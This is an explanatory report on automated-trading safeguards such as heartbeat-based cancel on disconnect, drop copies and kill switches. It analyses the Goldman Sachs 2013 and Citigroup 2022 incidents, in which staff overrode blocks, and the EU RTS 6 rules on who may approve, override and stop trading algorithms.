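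When CME disconnects a firm, it cancels the firm's waiting orders, with two main exceptions. Orders marked "good till cancel" or "good till date", which can be left open for days or longer, stay open, as do orders from any trader whose ID the firm hasn't registered for the service on that connection. CME Group's *Enable/Disable Cancel on Disconnect* explains that the service is on by default for new connections and that only administrators at the clearing firm can change the setting. This is sensible because the clearing firm bears the risk.

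Cboe's simpler rule for US shares cancels all of a member's open orders after two silent intervals, according to Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction*. The shortest interval Cboe supports is 5 seconds, and it recommends that setting for members whose lines are fast and reliable enough. The futures version has the same timing, but the exchange cancels good-till-cancel and good-till-date orders only if the firm has chosen that setting. The limit is shorter for firms that connect to the futures exchange through Cboe's own message format. They should send a heartbeat every second, and the exchange closes the connection after five seconds of silence, according to Cboe's *Heartbeats*.

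### How long stale orders stay open

Suppose crude oil is trading at $100 a barrel, and a firm has ten orders waiting at CME to buy it. Each order is for ten contracts, or 10,000 barrels. The highest is at $99.90 and the rest are spaced 10 cents apart down to $99.00. If all ten were filled, the firm would hold 100,000 barrels, worth about $10 million. The firm's connection fails just after it sends a heartbeat.

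At the same moment, the price starts to fall by $1 a minute. This is fast, but share indices fell at a similar pace in the Flash Crash. The table assumes that each order trades as soon as the price reaches it.

| Heartbeat interval | Orders cancelled after | Oil price by then | Barrels bought | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 10 seconds | $99.83 | 10,000 | About $700 |
| 20 seconds | 40 seconds | $99.33 | 60,000 | $19,000 |
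| 60 seconds | 120 seconds | $98.00 | 100,000 | $145,000 |

The firm still owns the oil after the orders are cancelled. Each further $1 fall in the oil price costs it $10,000 with the shortest heartbeat interval and $100,000 with the longest. The failure would do less harm if it came just before a heartbeat was due, because almost one interval would already have passed since the last heartbeat. The orders would then stay open for only a little over 5, 20 or 60 seconds, depending on the interval.

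A short interval does not protect against a sudden jump. E-Mini futures fell about 1.2% in half a second during the Flash Crash. If oil dropped to $98.80 that quickly, all ten orders would trade before any of these timeouts expired, and the firm would lose $65,000.

### A countdown that the trader must renew

Some crypto exchanges offer a different arrangement, often called a dead man's switch. The trader's program sends a request that starts a countdown at the exchange, and each new request restarts it. If the countdown runs out, the exchange cancels all the account's orders.

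For spot trading, Kraken's *cancel after* recommends a 60-second countdown renewed every 15 to 30 seconds. For futures, Kraken's *Dead man's switch* recommends renewing the countdown every 15 to 20 seconds, so that a brief network failure doesn't cancel the orders. The example in BitMEX's *Cancel All Of Your Order(s) After a Specified Timeout* renews it every 15 seconds, so three requests in a row can fail to arrive without triggering a cancellation. The drawback is that orders can stay open for 60 seconds after a failure, compared with 10 seconds at CME's shortest recommended setting.

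Both designs cancel orders when messages stop arriving, but they differ in which messages prevent cancellation. With FIX, the firm's connection software usually sends heartbeats automatically, and any order the firm sends has the same effect. With a countdown, only a renewal request works, and the firm chooses which part of its system sends it. A careful developer could make the trading program renew the countdown only after checking that its prices are current and its positions are within their limits. If a separate timer sends the renewals instead, they are no more informative than heartbeats.

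The countdown is also easy to leave off. At Kraken, once it runs out, it stays off until the program turns it on again, so a program that recovers from a failure and starts sending new orders may have no protection against the next failure. The Canadian exchange operator TMX has an optional cancel on disconnect that also blocks new orders on the affected connection, according to its *Order Types and Functionality Guide*.

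None of these arrangements requires a person to act for trading to continue, because a program can send heartbeats, renew a countdown and log back in on its own. With the limit on repeated executions, a person has to turn the program back on. That gives staff a regular occasion to check what the program is doing, although someone who has to restart it dozens of times a day may stop checking.

### Faulty trading over a working connection

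Heartbeat monitoring gave no protection against Knight's router because the router's connections stayed up throughout. Under the FIX rules, each unwanted order would have counted as evidence that the connection was active. A program that floods an exchange with mistaken orders therefore passes this check more easily than one that sends few orders.

A program can also get stuck without missing a heartbeat, because the strategy, which decides what to trade, often runs separately from the FIX engine, the software that manages the connection. If the strategy freezes while the engine keeps sending heartbeats, the exchange has no reason to cancel anything. The ten oil orders would stay open until they traded or expired, or until somebody noticed and cancelled them.

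FIX Trading Community warns that an engine may keep sending heartbeats when it isn't working properly, and suggests sending a test request to check. This tests only the engine, not the strategy behind it. In *HeartBeat Intervals and Disconnects*, an old discussion on the organisation's forum, one contributor complained that some engines gave the trading application no part in this "lower level" work. The CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) described heartbeats as monitoring an algorithm's ability to respond, but they do this only if the algorithm helps to produce them.

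A firm can detect a stalled strategy by having it update a counter each time it finishes a round of calculations. If the counter stops, the firm's trading engine can cancel the orders and then log out. It has to cancel first, because CME treats a completed logout as deliberate and leaves the orders in place. A technician who shuts down a faulty program cleanly could also leave its orders in place by logging out before cancelling them.

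A program may still be able to send orders after its market data has stopped arriving, so it keeps trading on old prices. The CFTC's release therefore suggested that heartbeats should also cover the market data connection, and that losing either connection should disable the program.

### Lost hedges and leftover orders

Cancelling all of a firm's orders can also cause a loss. Suppose a firm owns 50,000 barrels of oil at $100 and has a stop order at CME to sell them if the price falls to $99. A network fault interrupts its connection for 12 seconds. With a 5-second heartbeat interval, CME cancels the stop order after 10 seconds. CME leaves it to the user to enter cancelled orders again, and the firm's program doesn't do this when it reconnects. If oil falls to $97 before anyone notices that the order is missing, the firm loses $150,000 instead of about $50,000.

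A longer interval would have avoided this but left other orders exposed in a real failure. Cboe tells members to choose the interval according to the speed and reliability of their line. At CME, the firm could instead mark its stop order good till cancel, so that it stays in place after a disconnection, and leave its ordinary buy and sell orders to be cancelled automatically. This works only if the firm has identified its protective orders before the connection fails.

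The same exception causes trouble when a firm forgets it. A good-till-cancel order to buy oil at $99 stays at CME after a disconnection, even if the firm no longer wants the oil at that price. TMX's service leaves similar orders in place, along with orders to trade at the closing price.

Some failures don't trigger CME's automatic cancellation. If a firm's main connection fails and it has a backup, CME switches to the backup and leaves the orders in place. This is reasonable when the backup is attached to a program that knows about those orders. In other cases, the cancellation runs but has no effect. CME doesn't allow cancellations during part of the period before the market opens, so the firm has to wait until they are allowed again and then cancel the orders itself. An order may also trade before the cancellation reaches it.

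CME Group provides its cancel-on-disconnect service on a "best-efforts basis" and advises customers to log in or telephone after an unplanned disconnection to check their orders. In a fast market, a firm needs to know what it has bought sooner than these checks allow.

### Checking against a drop copy

A drop copy can show which orders traded and which were cancelled while the trading connection is down, provided it runs over a different line. In the oil example with a 5-second interval, the first order trades six seconds after the connection fails. The report of that trade can't reach the firm's program, which still shows no position. The drop copy shows the purchase of 10,000 barrels, followed by nine cancellations. Staff can sell 10,000 barrels elsewhere to offset the purchase without waiting for the connection to return. If only eight cancellations appear, one order is probably still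 open, and they should telephone the exchange.

This works only if the feed includes orders and cancellations, because a feed that reports only trades would show the purchase but not that the cancellation was missing.

Firms can run the same comparison, called reconciliation, all day. They check each order and trade in their own records against the exchange's copy and investigate anything that appears in only one. Messages take time to arrive, so the software has to allow a short delay before it raises an alert. Reconciliation can catch a program that fails to record its own trades and so keeps repeating them, a fault that heartbeat monitoring would miss.

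A drop copy needs its own heartbeats, because a silent feed could mean that nothing has traded or that the feed has failed. CME runs its feed as a separate session with its own heartbeats, as CME Group's *Drop Copy 4.0 Session Layer* describes.

If a runaway algorithm records its orders accurately, the firm's records will match the exchange's drop copy on every unwanted purchase. To detect the problem, the firm also has to compare the drop copy with what its customers ordered, or with a limit on its exposure. A drop copy can't stop trading, so an alert has to reach a person or a control that can.

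### The CFTC's questions and the industry's answer

The CFTC published its concept release in September 2013 to find out which safeguards futures firms and exchanges already used and whether it should require more. Two of its 124 questions concerned drop copies. In the first, the CFTC asked which reports exchanges and clearing houses offered, whether they cost extra, and which parts were most valuable. In the second, it asked what a standard report should contain and how soon it should arrive. Some clearing houses charged for the data, and the CFTC believed that not every firm chose to buy it.

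The release outlined a possible standard under which an exchange would send both the trading firm and its clearing firm a copy of each order as it arrived and each trade as it happened. The clearing firm could then see a customer's activity before the customer added to its positions, even when orders went straight to the exchange.

The CFTC suggested that users choose whether cancel on disconnect applied to their orders, provided that the clearing firm's risk manager could cancel any orders left in the market when the trading system was disconnected. This is a good answer to the problem of lost hedges, because somebody with a working connection can still remove the orders. The CFTC's numbered questions on order cancellation all dealt with kill switches, so firms had to address heartbeats and cancel on disconnect under general questions about use, cost and the need for regulation.

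FIA (2013) replied in December, with contributions from nearly 100 representatives of its member firms. It had surveyed trading firms that used their own money and, separately, futures brokers. All the trading firms that responded used or were considering some form of drop copy. All the brokers that responded used drop copies and could cancel orders, either in their own systems or at the exchange. FIA said cancel on disconnect was already in use and complemented kill switches. It argued for general principles rather than detailed requirements, which could soon become obsolete and might add to the risk.

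The surveys are weaker evidence than they appear. FIA questioned its own members, who had an interest in showing that they needed no new rules, and it is impossible to tell from "using or considering" how many trading firms had a working drop copy. Firms that had one may not have compared it with anything. FIA's argument against detailed rules is more persuasive for timeouts, because a 5-second interval that works on a reliable line causes false cancellations on a poor one. But a regulator could require every firm to choose a setting and know which of its orders would not be cancelled, without fixing the number of seconds.

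The CFTC followed the release with a proposed set of rules, *Regulation Automated Trading*, and invited comments until March 2016.

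## Operators who overrode the block: Goldman Sachs in 2013 and Citigroup in 2022

On 20 August 2013, Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to US exchanges in less than an hour. An automatic control blocked the orders when they went out too fast, but an employee repeatedly lifted the block. In 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created a basket of orders worth $444 billion and dismissed the warnings without reading them all.

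### Goldman's one-dollar options

An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. Goldman kept a list of options it was interested in trading, which it called "axes", and a matching engine compared them with customers' orders. An axe was supposed to stay in the engine until it was matched with a customer's order, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*.

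Goldman had introduced new software for this matching. The SEC (2015) found that a configuration error turned the axes into live orders, each priced at $1, which went to exchanges before the market opened. Selling a $5 option for $1 loses $4 a share, or $400 on a contract covering 100 shares.

Goldman checked the prices of its options orders, but before the market opened it allowed a range that the SEC considered unreasonably wide. A firm has some reason to be less strict that early, because few up-to-date prices are available. Even so, the SEC found that a range like the one Goldman used during the day would have stopped thousands of the orders.

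The control that worked shut off outgoing options orders once messages were leaving the firm faster than a set rate. The SEC calls these controls circuit breakers, although they stopped only Goldman's own orders.

The employee who lifted the blocks worked in Mission Control, the unit that monitored Goldman's trading systems. According to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015), he believed he had the authority, and no one objected. Goldman had policies on these blocks, but the SEC found that the firm hadn't distributed them properly and that the employees responsible didn't fully understand them.

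His colleagues' silence was a weak form of approval. They may have agreed with him, but they may also have been busy or assumed that he knew better. Under two-person authorisation, the block would have stayed in place unless one of them approved lifting it. That would have done Goldman little harm before the opening, because regular trading hadn't started.

SEC Actions reports that staff lifted the blocks repeatedly before the opening and for two minutes after it. Goldman had stopped creating the orders and begun to cancel them before the opening, so some people at the firm knew about the fault while others were still lifting blocks. A rate limit that trips again soon after someone lifts it is also a sign that the cause remains. Goldman could have let one employee lift a block once and required someone from the options desk to approve any further release.

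About 1.5 million contracts, covering 150 million shares, traded within minutes of the opening. Goldman's potential loss fell from $500 million to about $38 million after the exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades. Options sold for $1 regardless of their value were easier to recognise as mistakes than most of Knight's trades.

Goldman paid $7 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also found that the firm's written policies on software changes left out several precautions that would probably have prevented the incident. Separately, Goldman checked its capital use against its limit only every 30 minutes, and it had no automatic way to stop orders that exceeded the limit. At Knight's average pace, a firm's positions would grow by about $4.4 billion in 30 minutes.

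### Typing 58 million into the wrong field

Two UK regulators investigated Citigroup's trade. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises whether they are financially sound.

On Monday 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, Citigroup's London broker received a request to sell 24,800 futures on the MSCI World, an index of shares in many countries. A trader on its Delta One desk, which sells products that closely follow share prices, set out to hedge part of the resulting exposure by selling $58 million of European shares. A spreadsheet tool for splitting the index into individual shares wasn't working, so the trader used the desk's order-entry system directly and picked a ready-made list of shares.

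According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the order-entry system had one field for the dollar value of a basket and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. At $7,684.40 a unit, the order came to about $446 billion, close to the regulators' figure of $444 billion.

The trader did check the size. The field that normally showed the basket's value needed the previous day's closing price from an outside data feed, and the feed was down. The system used −1 as the price instead, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them. A blank field would have been safer, because it would have given the trader a reason to look elsewhere.

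### From $444 billion to $1.4 billion

The basket contained 349 orders, one for each company. The order-entry system checked them and sent those that passed to CitiSmart, which ran Citigroup's trading algorithms.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader creates the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop | 58 | $248 billion |
| CitiSmart receives | 291 | $196 billion |
| CitiSmart refuses | 7 | $7 billion |
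| Algorithm starts work on | 284 | $189 billion |
| CitiSmart later suspends | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still able to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The order-entry system had hard blocks on any single order worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. The mistaken orders averaged about $1.3 billion, so most of them passed. The intended orders would have averaged about $166,000, so the $2 billion limit was roughly 12,000 times their average size.

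These blocks also checked each order separately. When they rejected 58 orders from one basket, the other 291 still went ahead, although the rejections were strong evidence that the whole basket was wrong. Citigroup's New York Delta One desk had introduced a hard block on the total value of a basket in May 2013, and the limit stood at $4 billion in 2022. The London desk had no such limit, and the FCA concluded that one would have cancelled every order.

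London also had a hard block on orders larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading volume, but it applied only to orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. The FCA found that this block would also have stopped the whole basket if it had applied.

CitiSmart rejected seven orders, mostly by luck, because data was missing or markets were closed for the holiday. It sent the rest to an algorithm that spreads each order over the day according to the share's usual trading pattern. Because the algorithm used past volume, panic selling would not have sped it up, whereas it did speed up the large seller's program in the Flash Crash. On a holiday, though, a schedule designed for normal volume may have been too fast for the number of buyers.

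While the algorithm was selling, four controls in CitiSmart suspended 242 of the orders. The table's remaining value of $24.6 billion looks too low, because $189 billion less $163 billion is $26 billion. The $1.4 billion difference equals the value of the shares already sold, so the table probably leaves them out.

One of the four controls suspended an order when the share's price had moved 15% since the order arrived. Staff had raised the limit from 5% in March 2020 because the Covid pandemic had made prices more volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On 2 May the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion.

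The algorithm sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received, so its slow schedule, which was meant to get a good price, also did a lot to limit the damage. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. The regulators say only that the fall coincided with Citigroup's orders, but sudden sales across most of that index are the obvious explanation. Citigroup lost $48 million, about 3.4% of the value it sold.

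### The window with 711 warnings

Before the orders left the order-entry system, a window opened with 711 warning messages. It showed 18 lines at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override without scrolling through the list, which dismissed all the soft blocks at once.

Most of the messages were soft-block warnings about single orders over $50 million or over 30% of a share's average daily volume. Even the 18 visible lines probably included an obviously implausible order, such as one for more than $50 million in a basket meant to total $58 million.

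The most important message concerned a $100 million soft block on the whole basket. It was at the bottom of the list, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). Because of the missing price data, it reported only that the system could not find the basket's value.

A moment later another window appeared for the trader to confirm the trade. It showed 291 orders with a total value of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The system could evidently add up the orders without the index price, so it could have shown the total at the top of the first window.

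The FCA refers to two hard blocks, while the PRA says that 65 of the 711 alerts were hard blocks. The FCA appears to count the limits, and the PRA the messages they produced. Neither regulator explains why 58 blocked orders produced 65 messages. One possible explanation is that seven orders exceeded both limits and produced two messages each. CitiSmart also refused seven orders, which would bring the 58 to 65, but it did so later and for other reasons.

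### Alert fatigue

People who see many unimportant warnings tend to stop reading them, which is known as alert fatigue. The PRA describes a November 2020 incident on the same desk that suggests this had happened at Citigroup.

A trader was hedging a $12.5 million basket when the same kind of window warned that some orders would carry a price limit. The trader closed it and sent the orders. The warning was correct, because a software update meant for customers' orders had also applied price limits to the firm's own trades. Nobody had told the desk, and the trader noticed only because the orders were taking so long to fill. The trader explained afterwards that traders often saw the window because of problems with market data and price limits. The loss was minor, but the incident showed that a trader could dismiss the window even when its warning was correct.

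Three months earlier, in August 2020, Citigroup's auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders on some of the firm's share-trading desks had good reasons for overriding soft blocks, including those in the order-entry system that Delta One used. Regular override reviews, which FINRA commends, might have shown how routinely traders dismissed the window.

Alert fatigue doesn't fully explain the 2022 trade. The confirmation window was short and showed the true total, but the trader still clicked "OK". The trader may have done so out of habit, or may have stopped looking for errors after seeing 58 million on the earlier screen. The regulators' notices don't show which.

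The FCA criticised Citigroup for letting traders override warnings without scrolling through them. Forced scrolling would have slowed the trader down, but it would not have made 40 screens of similar messages much easier to take in. A single line comparing the basket's value with the $100 million limit would probably have worked better.

### Fourteen minutes of selling

Citigroup had two teams that should have noticed the trade after the trader missed it.

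| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The team that monitors the firm's own orders hands over to a desk that normally watches customers' orders |
| 08:54 | The trader enters the basket |
| 08:56 | The trader overrides the warnings and confirms the trade |
| 08:56:40 | CitiSmart starts processing the orders |
| 09:07 | The trader notices an unexpected position |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the orders |
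| 09:31 | The second monitoring team e-mails the covering desk |

The usual monitoring team, which had had one post vacant for a year, was on scheduled leave. In the six seconds after 08:56:40, the covering desk's screen received 284 alerts, each for an order over $25 million. The PRA noted that the screen linked all of them to one desk and one trader.

The covering desk didn't escalate any of them. It was busy with customers asking why the market was falling, and it phoned other trading desks and searched newswires for the cause. It learned that Citigroup was involved only when a senior manager said so, after the trader had cancelled the orders.

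The second team monitored the whole firm for signs of disorderly markets. Its software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about orders that CitiSmart had suspended, which hid most of the value involved. The team e-mailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader discovered the mistake at 09:07 while checking in a risk system that a junior colleague had recorded the customer's trade correctly. The screen should have shown that the desk was about $1.1 billion long, but it showed a short position of $800 million, mostly in European shares, that was growing quickly.

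Cancelling the orders took several attempts and another three and a half minutes. If most of the $800 million came from the mistaken basket, the algorithm sold about $600 million more in that time, over 40% of the total. The regulators don't mention anyone using a kill switch, which should have been quicker.

Citigroup's monitoring staff were less attentive than Goldman's employee, who at least responded when the blocks tripped. Most of Citigroup's suspension alerts came from a limit on the rate of messages, the same kind of control that Goldman's staff had lifted. But the Citigroup team with the authority to release suspended orders was absent, nobody covering for it released any, and the suspensions stayed in place.

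### What Citigroup had already learned

The November 2020 incident was one of several that the PRA cited. Two others show staff dealing badly with a block or a stop.

In May 2018 a customer wanted to move 3,516,027 shares in one company from another bank to Citigroup. Citigroup sent matching buy and sell orders to an exchange's closing auction, and the exchange rejected both because each was over its €20 million limit for a single order. Staff split the buy order in two to get under the limit, and an order for 2 million shares, with no price limit, reached the auction in time. They didn't see that the sell order had been rejected until the auction had closed. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The firm had no exposure until staff got round the block for the buy order alone.

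Citigroup responded by requiring a senior desk head to approve in advance any order without a price limit. This was a sensible use of two-person authorisation, because such orders are risky and the desk head could ask why one was necessary.

In May 2021 an exchange noticed that Citigroup's order router was sending about 600 orders a second for one company's shares. Four months earlier, the firm had switched off some checks in the router because CitiSmart already performed them. Because of a bug, this also disabled the router's control against duplicate orders, along with its price and volume checks. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alert because the duplicate-order control, which should have triggered one, was off.

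The exchange spotted the problem at 14:27. A technical support team asked a trading desk for approval to cancel the parent order, and had cancelled it by 14:45. By then the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders. The PRA doesn't say how much of the 18 minutes the approval took, but the router added another 36,000 orders every minute. The technical team should have been able to stop the router without the desk's approval.

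Citigroup also had an approval rule that its traders didn't know about. In a system that gave customers automatic price quotes, any change to the maximum trade size needed approval from a risk committee. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders made about 985 changes without approval, only 31 of which raised the limit. A committee reviewing about 70 changes a month would probably have approved them by habit. The increases, about two a month, deserved careful review, and the software should have refused each one until somebody approved it.

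### Fines and new limits

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling early. The FCA said the firm had not disputed its findings. The FCA started its calculation from the £480.8 million that desks using the order-entry system had earned since May 2013, when New York introduced its limit on baskets. The FCA's fine was therefore larger because London had gone nine years without the same limit.

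The PRA's case covered four years of weak controls, during which it repeatedly raised concerns. In a self-assessment in March 2021, Citigroup found weaknesses in all 11 areas the PRA had asked about, and it listed 59 actions to take. The PRA accepted that the firm had fixed most of the problems its auditors found during those years, but considered the work too slow.

Within four days of the trade, Citigroup cut the hard limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the 15% price limit to 5%. On 13 May it set a $4 billion hard block on baskets for the London desk and extended the 95% volume limit to orders that went through CitiSmart's algorithms. An outside reviewer, whom the PRA required Citigroup to appoint, found that these changes should prevent a similar incident. The reviewer also found that Citigroup had tested each system separately but had never followed an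 order through all of them. Nobody had tested what CitiSmart would do after a trader wrongly overrode a soft block.

The new limits would stop a $444 billion basket, but they could still let smaller mistakes through. If a trader meant to sell $58 million but entered $3.9 billion, more than twice what Citigroup actually sold on 2 May, the basket would fall below the $4 billion limit. Its 349 orders would average about $11 million, well below the $250 million limit and below the level at which a single order produced a warning. Unless the volume limit caught some of the orders, the firm would depend on the trader heeding the $100 million soft block on the basket, whose warning was at the bottom of the list in 2022. Neither regulator lists a redesigned warning window among the remedies.

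### Checking one's own mistake

The trader could have caught the error in the value field, the warning window or the final confirmation before the orders went out. These three checks were not independent, because at each one the trader still believed the basket was worth $58 million.

Asking people to confirm their own orders still has some value. The same trader realised something was wrong on seeing the short position at 09:07. The figure came from a different system and contradicted the number the trader had in mind. A confirmation works better if it makes a mistake surprising, for example by asking the trader to type the order's total value in dollars and comparing it with the system's figure. Here the trader would have typed $58 million, and the mismatch with the system's $196 billion would have stopped the trade without a second person.

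A second person looking at the same wrong figure would probably have agreed with it, as with Knight's installation. But someone who knew that the desk wanted to sell $58 million would almost certainly have refused on seeing the $196 billion total. More than one person approved Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders in 2020.

A second approver for every soft warning would soon develop the same habits as the traders, because the window appeared so often. A hard block can reject a $444 billion basket without anyone having to judge it. Two-person authorisation would be most useful for baskets between the $100 million soft limit and the $4 billion hard limit, which might be genuine large trades or serious mistakes. The algorithm was due to spread its sales over the rest of the day, so waiting a few minutes for a colleague to compare the total with the customer's request would have done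 little harm.

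## Rules on who may deploy, override and stop an algorithm

EU law sets out who at a trading firm must approve an algorithm, release a blocked order and watch for faults. The main text is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known in the industry as RTS 6 (short for "regulatory technical standards"). It has applied to investment firms that trade by algorithm since January 2018, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU. One of its stated aims is "reduced dependency on a single person or unit", but the number of people who must agree varies by decision.

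The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, drafted RTS 6. Its fullest account of how it reads the rules is the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, published in February 2026. The briefing drew on a 2024 review of pre-trade controls, which ESMA and national regulators carried out after the Nordic flash crash of 2022. They found that most firms had the controls but ran them in different ways, not always robustly. The briefing is not binding, and firms don't have to explain why they depart from it, though a firm that ignores it can expect questions from its regulator.

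### Approving a new or changed algorithm

Under Article 5 of RTS 6, a person designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update. The firm must also keep a record of every material change to its trading software, showing what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

Article 5 doesn't require the person who makes a change and the person who approves it to be different people. A firm could designate its lead developer as the approver, and the same name would then appear twice in the record. The drafters probably expected two names, since there would otherwise be little reason to record them separately. A firm that wants two-person authorisation therefore has to require it in its own procedures or, better, enforce it with installation software that rejects an approval from whoever made the change.

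Article 11 also requires someone designated by senior management to review any material change to the live trading environment before it is made. Larger changes need deeper reviews.

A review under Article 11 might not have prevented Knight's failure, because the new router code worked and the article doesn't require anyone to check the servers after an installation. A review might have helped more on the morning of the failure, when Knight's team removed the new code while the router was still trading. The removal would almost certainly have counted as a material change, and a reviewer might have asked what the old code would do with the orders still arriving.

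Article 8 can limit the damage if the approver misses something. Before deployment, the firm must limit the number of securities the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of trading venues it uses. If a firm limits a new program to a $1 million position and the program loses 7% of that, as Knight's did, the loss is $70,000. The limits still have to be right. Infinium's oil program had a position cap, but the program's configuration made the cap useless. A second person can check a handful of limits in minutes, which is much easier than finding a flaw in the code.

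In the UK, the PRA (2018) expects trading, risk management and the other control functions at the firms it supervises to each sign off the risks that concern them. It also expects firms to have code tested by people who did not help develop it, and not to split a large change into small ones that receive lighter testing. Separate sign-offs should work better than several signatures under the same statement, because each approver assesses different risks. They are no guarantee, however, as these expectations were already in force when Citigroup switched off some checks in its order router and accidentally disabled others.

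### Changes to the kill switch itself

ESMA counts changes to limits, alert triggers and kill-switch logic as material, because a firm could review its trading code carefully and still let one technician alter the controls around it. Firms must approve and record these changes, and ESMA considers it good practice to think about retesting afterwards.

A fault in a kill switch can stay hidden for years. Suppose a technician changes the switch to send cancellations in batches of 100, to avoid overloading the exchange, and a bug stops it after the first batch. A similar bug in a trading program would soon produce odd results, but the kill switch may not run until an emergency, when it would cancel 100 orders and leave the rest. The PRA expects firms to test these controls periodically, including how quickly they work.

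Counting a new limit as a material change also makes it harder to loosen a control and forget about it. Citigroup widened a price limit in March 2020 and did not review it for two years. A reviewer could have approved the wider limit for a month and required a new decision after that.

ESMA describes it as good practice to update limits during the trading day, as the firm measures how its own orders affect the market. This makes it harder to require that risk managers review limits, because software may raise a limit by itself before any risk manager has reviewed the new figure. A firm could let the software tighten limits automatically but require a person to approve any loosening.

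### Releasing a blocked order

Article 15 of RTS 6 requires automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. Article 15(6) allows a firm to send an order that these limits have blocked, for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. It requires "verification by the risk management function and authorisation by a designated individual".

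This is closer to two-person authorisation than the deployment rule is, because traders can't verify their own orders unless they also work in risk management. Grammatically, though, the verification and authorisation apply to the firm's "procedures and arrangements", so a firm might argue that risk management only has to check the procedure once. That reading seems strained, since the same paragraph limits the procedures to specific trades. If the designated individual also works in risk management, one person could both verify and authorise the order, though the trader would still have to persuade somebody else.

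ESMA's briefing seems stricter. Traders should not be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, without a prior thorough review of the limits behind it. Risk management and compliance should take part in any revision of those limits. ESMA does not accept a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can lift it. Traders also should not split a blocked order into smaller ones to get round the limit, as Citigroup's staff did with an exchange's limit in 2018.

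It is unclear how this fits with Article 15(6), which allows an exception for one trade and doesn't mention reviewing the limit. ESMA can't have meant to abolish the exception, because it tells firms in the same briefing to have written procedures for using it, and non-binding guidance can't remove what the regulation allows. The two are probably compatible if ESMA is objecting to a trader releasing the order with the help of a willing colleague. Risk management could still examine the limit, decide it is unsuitable for this order, and ask the designated individual to authorise the release.

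When a limit blocks a legitimate order, releasing that order alone is safer than raising the limit, provided somebody also looks into why the limit blocked it. Suppose a firm blocks single orders above $250 million, and a customer wants to sell $300 million of shares. If risk management raises the limit to $350 million and forgets to restore it, a mistaken order for $340 million will pass the next day. If it releases only the customer's order, the limit still blocks any other order above $250 million.

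Waiting for approval can be expensive. If the price falls by 0.1% a minute, a ten-minute delay costs about 1% of the $300 million order, or $3 million. The trader can't sell the first $250 million in the meantime, because that would be splitting the order to avoid the limit. A firm can shorten the wait by keeping an approver on duty. If approvers have to release genuine orders every day, the limit is probably too low.

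Soft blocks remain optional, although ESMA strongly recommends them, and traders may override them alone. ESMA suggests requiring the trader to take an active step first, such as re-entering the order's details. Whether this catches an error depends on which details are re-entered, because Citigroup's trader could have typed 58 million into the wrong field again. ESMA also wants repeated soft blocks to alert the staff who monitor trading. When the Citigroup trader dismissed 711 messages at once, such an alert would have drawn the attention of someone who was not expecting a $58 million basket.

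### Checking child orders against the parent

ESMA tells firms to apply size limits to both parent and child orders, and to check that the child orders together don't exceed the parent. It says checking each child order separately does not meet supervisory expectations.

ESMA says the check on the total is meant to prevent "possible loops" in the program, which is what happened in Knight's router. It issued this guidance more than 13 years after the Knight incident, and the underlying regulation doesn't spell out the check. ESMA doesn't report how many firms lacked the check, but it had little reason to add the instruction if every firm already used it.

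### Two people watching

Article 16 requires both the trader in charge and risk management, or a separate risk control function, to monitor algorithms in real time. The risk staff must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. ESMA adds that the head of a trading desk is not independent of its traders, and that an IT department lacks the powers or tools to challenge them. By that standard, Knight had no second line of defence on the morning of its failure, because it relied mainly on its technology team.

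The monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of the event. At Knight's average pace, a firm would add about $12.5 million to its positions in that time, and another $150 million for each minute that nobody acted on the alert. A quick alert is therefore of little use unless it reaches someone who can stop the program.

RTS 6 is vague about who may stop an algorithm. It requires monitoring staff to take remedial action where necessary, and gives risk and compliance staff the authority to "challenge" traders. It doesn't expressly allow risk staff to stop an algorithm when the trader disagrees. The PRA goes further and expects risk staff to be able to restrict algorithmic trading. A firm would be wise to put this power in writing, so that traders and risk managers don't have to settle who is in charge during a fast-moving fault.

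### Why one person should be able to stop trading

Article 12 requires every firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every venue where it trades. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the others in place.

In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA told firms that they didn't have to connect all their systems to one button and could combine several switches with written procedures. But "a single decision" had to be enough to withdraw all the orders, or any subset, immediately. A firm with separate systems for shares and futures can therefore have a switch for each, but one decision should be enough to use both.

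Requiring two signatures to use the kill switch is hard to defend when the firm must be able to cancel "immediately", and a simple calculation shows why it would be a bad rule. A firm could claim that the two people were making a single decision together, since ESMA was answering a question about software and a single decision can come from more than one person.

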